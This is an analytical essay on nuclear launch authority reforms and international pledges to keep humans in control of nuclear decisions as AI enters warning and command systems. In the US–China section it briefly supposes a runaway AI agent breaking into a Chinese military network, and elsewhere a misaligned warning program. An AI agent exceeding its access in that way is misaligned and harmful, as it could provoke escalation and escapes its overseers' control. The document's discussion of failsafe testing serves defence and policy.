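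The veto could also stop a justified response. If each of the two had a 10 per cent chance of objecting during a real attack, the chance of a veto would be 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Such a veto would be less serious than it sounds, because the three could decide again after the first explosions, when nobody would doubt that the attack was real.

Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman from California, proposes a lighter check. His office's one-page summary, *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025*, says the secretary of defence would have to certify to congressional leaders that a nuclear first strike was valid and legal, but Congress would not vote. The bill makes exceptions for defending the United States and its allies from nuclear attack, including one for launch on warning. In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters (2026) accepts that critics have a valid point when they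 say this exception weakens the bill.

A legal certificate is reliable only if the facts behind it are correct. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, thinks a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans could be lawful, if someone could show a lawyer that it would have that effect. If planning software greatly overestimated the lives a strike would save, the secretary could certify a disastrous strike in good faith.

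The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, also Democrats, would bar the government from spending money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Gronlund discusses a similar rule as a possible addition to her own plan, but hers would require only a majority vote in both houses.

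Under the bill, an attack counts as a first strike unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have first confirmed to the president that there "has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or certain allies. The text doesn't exempt launch on warning, so read literally, it would stop a president from launching before any warhead had landed. But the bill doesn't define a nuclear strike, and two officials who believed a false warning might tell the president that one had begun.

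The bill also doesn't require the strike to have come from the country the president wants to attack. If terrorists set off a bomb in an American city and forged evidence pointed to Russia, the bill would no longer restrain the president.

None of these bills has come close to passing.

| Bill | Introduced | Last known action |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, House | May 2025 | Sent to two committees, no further action by June 2026 |
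| Lieu, House | January 2025 | Sent to two committees, no further action by May 2026 |
| Markey, Senate | January 2025 | Sent to one committee, no further action by March 2026 |

The dates for Peters's bill come from LegiPlex's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, and the dates for the other two bills come from wtfvote.us' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. All three will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Markey and Lieu have been trying to pass theirs since 2017. A weaker bill from 2022, ProPublica's *H.R.8902* shows, would only have required the defence secretary to notify Congress before nuclear weapons were used in an undeclared war, and it lapsed. In a 2023 poll, 61 per cent of Americans said they were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a launch, but Peters's bill has only two cosponsors.

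### Slower launches and a promise not to go first

Other reforms leave the president in sole charge but limit what he can order or how quickly the armed forces can carry it out.

No first use is a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. A president could adopt or break it without anyone else's consent. China officially has such a policy. The United States has never adopted one, although members of Congress have introduced bills to do so.

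A pledge by one side never to strike first might also help the other side recognise a false alarm. A Chinese officer who believed such a pledge from the United States would have more reason to doubt a warning of a large American missile attack. But it is hard to make a pledge convincing. China has made one, and few American planners seem willing to rely on it while China's arsenal is growing so fast.

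Ending launch on warning would mean waiting until a warhead had landed before launching. A false alarm about missiles from Russia would become clear within about half an hour, because nothing would explode. Waiting would also show whether a real missile carried a nuclear warhead, which can't be determined by sensors while the missile is in flight.

Corrections can be slow even when the mistake is simple. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The armed forces had detected no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a text message correcting the warning, longer than a missile takes to arrive from Russia.

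Presidents can already choose to wait, which planners call riding out an attack. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could survive a first attack and didn't need to launch during it. The reform would make waiting compulsory. By waiting, the United States could lose the 400 warheads in its silos, which are less than a quarter of its deployed warheads, along with any bombers still at their bases and submarines in port.

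In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020), a former missile launch officer, proposed taking away presidents' options of first use and launch on warning. He also called for a command system that could keep working after an attack. His plan depends on this system because waiting is only safe if someone survives to give the order and can get it to the submarines.

Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack". The president would choose a response while the missiles were in the air but tell the armed forces to carry it out later. If nothing exploded in the meantime, the president could presumably cancel the order. Dumbacher doubts the military would accept this, because of its effect on deterrence and on allies' confidence.

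Lowering alert levels, for example by switching off the missiles' guidance systems, would make a quick launch physically harder. A new president could immediately reverse a policy of not launching on warning, but crews would need time to ready the missiles again. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the arms control advocate Tom Collina recommend both taking land-based missiles off alert and ending launch on warning.

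Weaver has two objections. The guidance system of the Minuteman, the current land-based missile, is designed to run all the time and often fails to restart after maintenance, so nobody knows how many missiles would work when the president needed them. He also fears that in a crisis Russia and the United States would race to put their missiles back on alert, and whichever finished first would be tempted to attack.

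The technical objection is strong for the Minuteman, but engineers could design its replacement to restart reliably. The race would still make a crisis more frightening, but it would matter less if both sides kept enough submarines hidden at sea, because finishing first wouldn't let either side escape retaliation.

Weaver would instead reduce the pressure to launch by sending more submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert when a crisis began, so that losing the silos would matter less. Knight-Boyle replies that an enemy could mistake these steps for preparations to attack. The enemy's AI warning software could make the same mistake.

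Failsafe reviews don't require anyone else to approve a launch, and a government can order one without waiting for its rivals. To test for risks from AI, reviewers could feed false sensor data into the warning system, plant an invented report in the president's briefing, or check whether one faulty program could affect two supposedly independent sensors. Knight-Boyle recommends similar work, with teams continually attacking America's own warning and command systems to find weaknesses, and sees no obvious downside. Such testing will become more important as the Pentagon modernises its equipment. But no review can find every flaw, and outsiders can't easily check whether a government has fixed the ones it found.

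### Testing the reforms against AI

The reforms can be tested against three of the ways AI could lead to an American launch: a false warning from faulty software, a deepfake that provokes a president to strike first in a crisis, and an order that an intruder has forged or altered. The judgements in the table are inferred from the terms of each reform.

| Reform | Extra consent for retaliation? | False warning | Deepfake in a crisis | Forged or altered order |
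|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gronlund's plan | Yes, if the other two can be reached | Partly, but all three may see the same false data | Probably, if either official checks the video | Only if crews can verify all three approvals |
| Peters's bill | No | No | Partly, if the defence secretary objects | No |
| Markey–Lieu bill | No, but two officials must confirm a nuclear strike | Perhaps, depending on what counts as a strike | Yes, unless Congress authorises the attack | No |
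| No first use | No | No, because the president thinks he is retaliating | Partly, if the president keeps the pledge | No |
| Ending launch on warning | No | Yes, if the president waits for an explosion | No | No |
| Lower alert levels | No | Mostly, but submarines could still fire | Partly, through delay | Partly, through delay |
| Failsafe reviews | No | Partly, if they find the fault | A little, through better checks on information | Partly, if they find the weakness |

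Consent rules work best against a deepfake, which is also the case where the present system offers the most protection. With no attack under way, officers would have time to question the order, and someone could discover that the video was fake. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he couldn't imagine officers simply carrying out an illegal order in that situation. Weaver is more worried about an erratic president during a war, when the legal case for a strike is easier to make. A deepfake would also be most believable during a war.

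A false warning leaves much less time for questions, and the officers who might object would see the same false data as the president. Peters's bill wouldn't apply, and a no-first-use pledge wouldn't help, since the president would believe that the other side had launched first. Gronlund's plan does cover retaliation, but ending launch on warning would be more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the error.

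Rules about who may give a launch order do little against a forged one. Missile crews can't tell whether the defence secretary has certified a strike or Congress has declared war, so they would obey any message with the right codes. Gronlund's plan could help if each of the three officials held part of the code that unlocks the weapons, but she doesn't propose this. Splitting the code would also mean that losing one part could block a real order.

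Lowering alert levels is the only reform in the table that would directly slow all three kinds of launch. Combining it with regular failsafe reviews and a ban on launch on warning would cover more cases than any of the bills before Congress. But American reforms can't prevent a mistaken launch in another country, and the United States would be the most likely target of one from Russia.

### Would the reforms weaken deterrence?

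Critics of consent rules worry that a slower response would tempt an enemy to attack. The delay would rarely matter for a first strike, because the president would choose when to start. Peters adds that the defence secretary would almost certainly be reachable during a crisis. The Markey–Lieu bill faces a stronger objection, because getting a declaration of war from Congress would take much longer and could warn the enemy. The bill's supporters would say that starting a nuclear war ought to be slow.

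The president has far less time to decide on retaliation. The Congressional Research Service reports that both sides of the debate agree the president couldn't consult Congress during a nuclear attack. Gronlund's plan avoids that problem by involving only two more people and briefing them at the same time as the president. The three might still argue for longer than the ten minutes available, in which case the country would in effect ride out the attack and then retaliate from submarines.

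Some defenders of the present system see no special danger in keeping the option of a quick launch, because a president can always wait, and he and his advisers would be unlikely to treat ambiguous data as an all-out attack. This is reasonable if the data look ambiguous, but faulty software could make a false alarm look like clear evidence of an attack.

Another problem, Wellerstein notes, is that an enemy might block retaliation by killing one of the people who must consent. He suggests that the rule could lapse in certain circumstances and leave one person in charge, as in Gronlund's plan. That would remove the incentive to kill the Speaker, but someone who had already fooled the president could then cut off the other two, making the rule lapse just when it was needed. A better fallback might be to let the president act alone only after a nuclear explosion had confirmed the attack.

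American allies have particular doubts about no first use. Countries such as Japan and Poland have no nuclear weapons and rely partly on an American threat to use them in a war. Dumbacher warns that limiting this threat could conflict with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because a worried ally might build its own. The United States can also defend allies by other means. When Putin threatened to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in 2022, the United States said it would respond with conventional forces.

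Allies have also feared that an American president would use nuclear weapons too readily. In 1950, after Truman said he was considering their use in Korea, the British prime minister flew to Washington to ask for a promise of consultation, which Truman refused to give in writing. In 1958 the two countries agreed on procedures for deciding jointly whether to use American weapons based in Britain, but only as far as circumstances allowed. A check on first use could reassure allies who remember this history, though it would alarm those who most want American protection.

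### Can anyone limit the president's power?

Knight-Boyle thinks a veto for the defence secretary would raise constitutional and democratic problems, because an unelected official could overrule the elected commander in chief. The veto might also be a weak check, since the president appoints the secretary. Gronlund's choice of the vice president and Speaker partly answers these objections, because both hold elected office and the president can't dismiss them. But a law that gave the Speaker a veto over military orders could still face a challenge for mixing the powers of Congress and the president.

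The Markey–Lieu bill relies on Congress's power over spending. In *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, Sirota argues that few people dispute this power and that the bill would give officers a clear reason to refuse an order. Giving them that reason could be the bill's main practical value, since a president determined to attack might ignore the law but would still need officers to carry out his order. Knight-Boyle thinks the bill could raise serious constitutional problems if the country were already at war, when the president's powers as commander in chief are strongest.

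Wellerstein considers appeals to the Constitution a distraction, because the Constitution was written in the 18th century and doesn't say how a country should decide on nuclear war. He also thinks the argument about civilian control supports involving a second civilian. If only generals can stop a reckless president, the armed forces hold the real veto, and a second civilian would be a more democratic check.

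These legal problems mostly disappear if the president accepts the limits voluntarily. Gronlund believes that future presidents would find it hard to abandon her plan. Knight-Boyle, however, thinks that no president is likely to restrict his own authority, and that a successor could easily reverse the change. She concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, and that only eliminating the weapons would remove the danger.

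### Who is worried about AI?

Much of the support for these reforms has little to do with AI. Markey and Lieu introduced their bill days after Trump first took office, and Markey cited Trump's remarks about nuclear attacks on terrorists (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers Introduce Bill Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2017). Sirota supports the bill because he fears that Trump will use nuclear weapons against Iran. Peters writes about an impulsive president and mentions AI only as another possible threat to civilization. Gronlund's memo discusses leaving the launch decision to one person and the risk of launching by mistake, but doesn't mention AI.

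Dumbacher thinks the main danger from AI is inaccurate information entering intelligence or command systems, and she also mentions deepfakes. The Rome Declaration also links AI to failsafe reviews and human control of launch decisions. But Dumbacher considers limits on first use more achievable than changes to retaliation, so even an advocate who worries about AI may support a reform that does little about false warnings.

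The bills concentrate on first use because of concern about an impulsive president, whom someone else must be able to refuse. Ending launch on warning would instead help a careful president with bad information by giving him time to find out that it's wrong, and it wouldn't give anyone a veto. It wouldn't require an act of Congress either. The president would keep sole authority over whether and how to retaliate, and would lose only the option of retaliating before the first warhead landed. That may make it easier for a president to accept than any of the consent rules.

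## What have governments agreed about AI and nuclear launch?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some version of a promise to keep people in control of nuclear launch. No treaty contains this promise, and the versions differ in whether they cover only the decision to launch or also the information used to make it. States give up much less by making this promise than by scrapping missiles or ending launch on warning, which would take away a real option, because few governments want a machine to make the decision.

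### The first pledges

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, suggested the same year that the United States say this. He recalls on ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would let AI decide. He thinks the sentence slipped into official policy almost because the officials had bigger problems.

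The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording that governments have used since then. In August 2022, in a joint paper to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The Biden administration made a similar promise that October in its Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy. This promise covered decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

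The most demanding word in the 2022 paper is "informing", because it extends the promise to the warnings, intelligence reports and lists of options that reach a leader. The three governments promised to keep people involved in that work, but they didn't promise to keep AI out of it. Human involvement doesn't rule out errors, since the analyst who sent out the false report about a Chinese ship was involved in every step.

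These are political commitments, so a government can drop them without breaking any law. In 2023 the United States drafted a declaration on military AI for other countries to join. The draft had a sentence very close to the one in the 2022 paper, but the published version doesn't include it, as Kimball pointed out in his July 2026 speech for the Arms Control Association.

### Biden, Xi and Congress

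China and Russia had not joined the Western pledge. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked them to match it, according to OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (2024).

China partly did so on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru. Each government's account of the meeting included a sentence affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then the senior White House official for arms control, says on ChinaTalk that the United States had worked for a couple of years to get that sentence. He considers its inclusion in both accounts a win, but he wouldn't call it an agreement. He says it shows only that the two countries have the same intent. McGuire adds that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

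The sentence is also much narrower than the Western one, because it mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system falsely reported an attack and Xi ordered a launch in response, a person would still have made that decision.

The following month Congress put a version of the principle into American law. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not undermine the rule requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. This wording covers how an order is carried out, but not the information that led to it. As a statement of policy, it gives officials a standard to follow but sets no penalty for ignoring it.

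Some members of Congress had wanted a stricter rule. In April 2023 Senator Markey and Representative Lieu, who also sponsor the first-use bill, joined two colleagues in introducing the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. A spending ban would have been harder for a president to evade than a policy statement, but Congress didn't pass the bill.

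### The UN resolution and the 2026 conference

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command and control. The Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to put that principle into practice. Few of these states have explained how they would do so. General Assembly resolutions like this one are recommendations, so no state has to comply.

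Governments could disagree about what "initiate" means. When an AI warning program detects what looks like a missile, it sets off the emergency conference in which the president decides whether to launch. One government might say the program initiated that decision, and another that it only supplied information.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference could have turned these statements into a shared text, but it ended without agreement. The national reports for the conference still updated several governments' positions. The Trump administration kept the Biden-era pledge almost unchanged. The next table gives a recent statement from each state.

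| State | Occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Conference report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" "for informing and executing the President's decisions" |
| Russia | Conference report, 2026 | Human judgement has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| France | Conference report, 2026 | Refers back to the 2022 promise |
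| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| India | Disarmament speech, February 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Reply to an earlier UN resolution | Supports "meaningful human control" of nuclear use |
| Israel and North Korea | – | None listed by the Arms Control Association |

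### What Russia has left out

Russia told the UN in December 2024 that it considered human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", and that the person who decides to use force is responsible for it. In its 2026 report, it called human involvement in nuclear matters an "immutable constant", under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders.

But Russia has not promised in either statement that a person will approve every launch. A "decisive role" could mean that an official switches on an automatic system during a crisis, and the system then launches without further approval. Neither statement explains what part Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after a first strike, would play today.

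Russia also opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because it has no clear definition in international law. It objects to "predictability", "explainability" and several other terms for the same reason. The objection is reasonable, since nobody has agreed on what these terms require. But without any such terms, each government can decide for itself what counts as human control.

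### The US–China talks of 2026

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, has held unofficial talks on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. American and Chinese participants have also written together about rules for military AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection that includes a contribution by Sisson. Unofficial talks let experts test ideas that their governments aren't ready to discuss, but don't commit either government to anything.

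The two presidents met again in Washington in September and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

The incident channel could reduce nuclear risk even though it isn't about nuclear weapons. If a runaway AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese military network during a crisis, China might think the United States was preparing an attack. A quick message from Washington could explain what had happened, though China would have to decide whether to believe it. The details of the channel were still unsettled in mid-November, and Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that the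 leaders would discuss them in Shenzhen.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also told an audience in November that the dialogue would cover "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that he called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

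Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 sentence because it covers all major military operations. It is also weaker in some ways, because being "involved" in a decision is less than controlling it, and he didn't mention nuclear weapons.

The evidence for the agreement is thinner too. In 2024 both governments published the same sentence, but the 2026 version comes from an interview with an American official. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report, Xi says only that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that, the day after the meeting, the United States had not published its own account of the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported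 that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, where the three issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Financial Express' *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum* lists the declaration's subjects as nuclear risks, energy and international institutions, so the three-way commitment on AI in nuclear arsenals mentioned in earlier reports does not seem to have materialized so far. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

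The history of that sentence is a reason not to expect much from wording alone. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces it to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Russia and the four other recognised nuclear powers repeated it on 3 January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. Reagan and Gorbachev had gone beyond wording in 1987, when they welcomed an agreement to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals. The AI incident channel could become something similar if the two governments build it.

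### What "human control" leaves open

Under a definition the Pentagon has used since 2012, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon can't attack a target until that person has selected it and authorised the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated attack, which otherwise goes ahead. With full automation, nobody can intervene.

Other governments haven't adopted these definitions for nuclear weapons. If a system would launch missiles five minutes after detecting an attack unless the president cancelled, the president would be on the loop, not in it, by the Pentagon's definition. Another government could call the same arrangement human control because its leader could cancel the launch. SIPRI (2025) finds broad agreement that people should stay in control of nuclear decisions, but differing views among states and experts on what that means.

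Even a strict definition wouldn't guarantee good judgement. Let *e* be the yearly chance that AI wrongly convinces officers that an attack is under way, and *r* the chance that the president rejects the false warning. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch is then

*e* × (1 − *r*)

If *e* is 1 per cent and the president would reject 99 false warnings in 100, the risk is 0.01 per cent a year. If the president would reject only half of them, the risk is 0.5 per cent, or 50 times higher. The United States would be keeping its promise in both cases. More time and a source of evidence that doesn't depend on the same software would lower the risk by raising *r*.

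War on the Rocks similarly argues that hidden errors and processing too fast for people to supervise can cause escalation whether or not a person is in the loop. It urges states to do more than promise human oversight.

It is also unclear how many decisions the promise covers. Vaddi describes a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike the targets themselves. No American nuclear weapon works this way now, but he can imagine people seeing benefits in it in thirty years. McGuire insists that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he expects leaders to delegate a lot, and thinks AI might make some later decisions on nuclear use. That seems hard to reconcile with the American promise, which applies "in all cases" and also covers ending nuclear use. If machines made the later decisions, they could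 greatly expand a war that a person had started with one strike.

The pledges also don't stop AI in conventional weapons from provoking a nuclear war. Kimball worries in his editorial that autonomous weapons could attack an enemy's nuclear bases or command posts and prompt nuclear retaliation. If a person ordered that retaliation, no government would have broken its pledge.

Compliance with international limits would be hard to verify, and Lin includes this difficulty among his five principles for AI in nuclear forces. American officials would be reluctant to show a Chinese inspector their launch software because the inspector might find weaknesses to attack, and if they did show it, they could replace it the next day. The inspector might also see an officer at a console without learning whether the officer ever questions what appears on it.

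### Kimball's firebreaks

Kimball calls the rule that people must decide "necessary" but "insufficient". He wants the main nuclear-armed states to formally commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and then to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks". These are barriers in a command system that block any AI-enabled action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a person approves it.

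For example, he said in his July speech that warning software should have no physical connection to the systems that launch weapons, so that a false alarm could never become a launch order by itself. He would also bar AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans, or new targets during a nuclear war.

Physical separation would be a strong protection against a malfunction or a misaligned warning program, but it would not stop a president who believed a false warning from ordering a launch. The ban on AI choosing targets goes further than the existing pledges, because it would keep AI from drawing up some of the options a president sees.

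That ban would probably meet the most resistance. Vaddi thinks AI could help the United States rely on fewer nuclear weapons. If planners aren't sure where a mobile missile is, they may set aside two or three warheads to destroy it. A conventional drone that can wait nearby and find the missile might replace those warheads. But a force of such drones would also make China or Russia more afraid of a disarming attack, so using them to reduce warheads could make the nuclear balance less stable.

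Armed forces will also worry that an automated barrier might fail and block a genuine order. Engineers could add an override, but an intruder would look for it. Physically separating the systems seems safer than relying on one program to restrain another.

Several of Kimball's other proposals would make the promise easier to check. Military officials would regularly report how they use AI in nuclear operations, perhaps to a standing group of government experts, and independent auditors would confirm that they follow good practice. Auditors from a state's own parliament or government could probably see more than foreigners, but their findings would reassure a rival less. Kimball also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation and agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Slower retaliation would help even if another state cheated on its AI promises.

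### A first step or a distraction?

Supporters of the modest rule can point out that China and the United States have made progress on almost no other nuclear subject. China refuses to join talks on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller. Before the Beijing summit, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argued that the two leaders could still make important progress by telling each other how they thought AI might lead to nuclear escalation. The Financial Times' *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* argues for more ambitious rules but concedes that China and Russia probably won't accept them in the short run.

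Critics such as Singer, in AI Frontiers, reply that governments are promising not to do something they had little intention of doing, while more likely dangers get less attention. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that existing efforts don't adequately address the new ways autonomous weapons and AI advice can lead to escalation, or the danger of continuing to rely on nuclear deterrence.

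The rule has some value. Research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggests that automating a nuclear threat could make opponents back down, so a government may one day be tempted to do it. A public promise not to would make this more embarrassing. The promise would matter most for a weaker state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike, but such a state would also be the most likely to break it.

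There is little evidence that the pledge has displaced talks on reductions. China was rejecting those talks before anyone proposed a rule on AI, and New START expired for unrelated reasons. McGuire's account suggests that the first American pledge took very little of the Pentagon's attention. Better evidence of a distraction comes from Shenzhen, where Bessent presented a promise about AI as a major achievement at a summit that produced no plan for arms control talks. Leaders who can claim progress this easily may feel less pressure to attempt anything harder.

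Whether that happens depends on what officials do with the promise. The Washington research group CNAS (2026) proposes handing the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. They could compare how each side tests its warning software, or agree on what an officer must check before passing on an AI-generated alert. China can refuse to discuss its warhead count and still want assurance that the United States won't mistake a Chinese space rocket for an attack.
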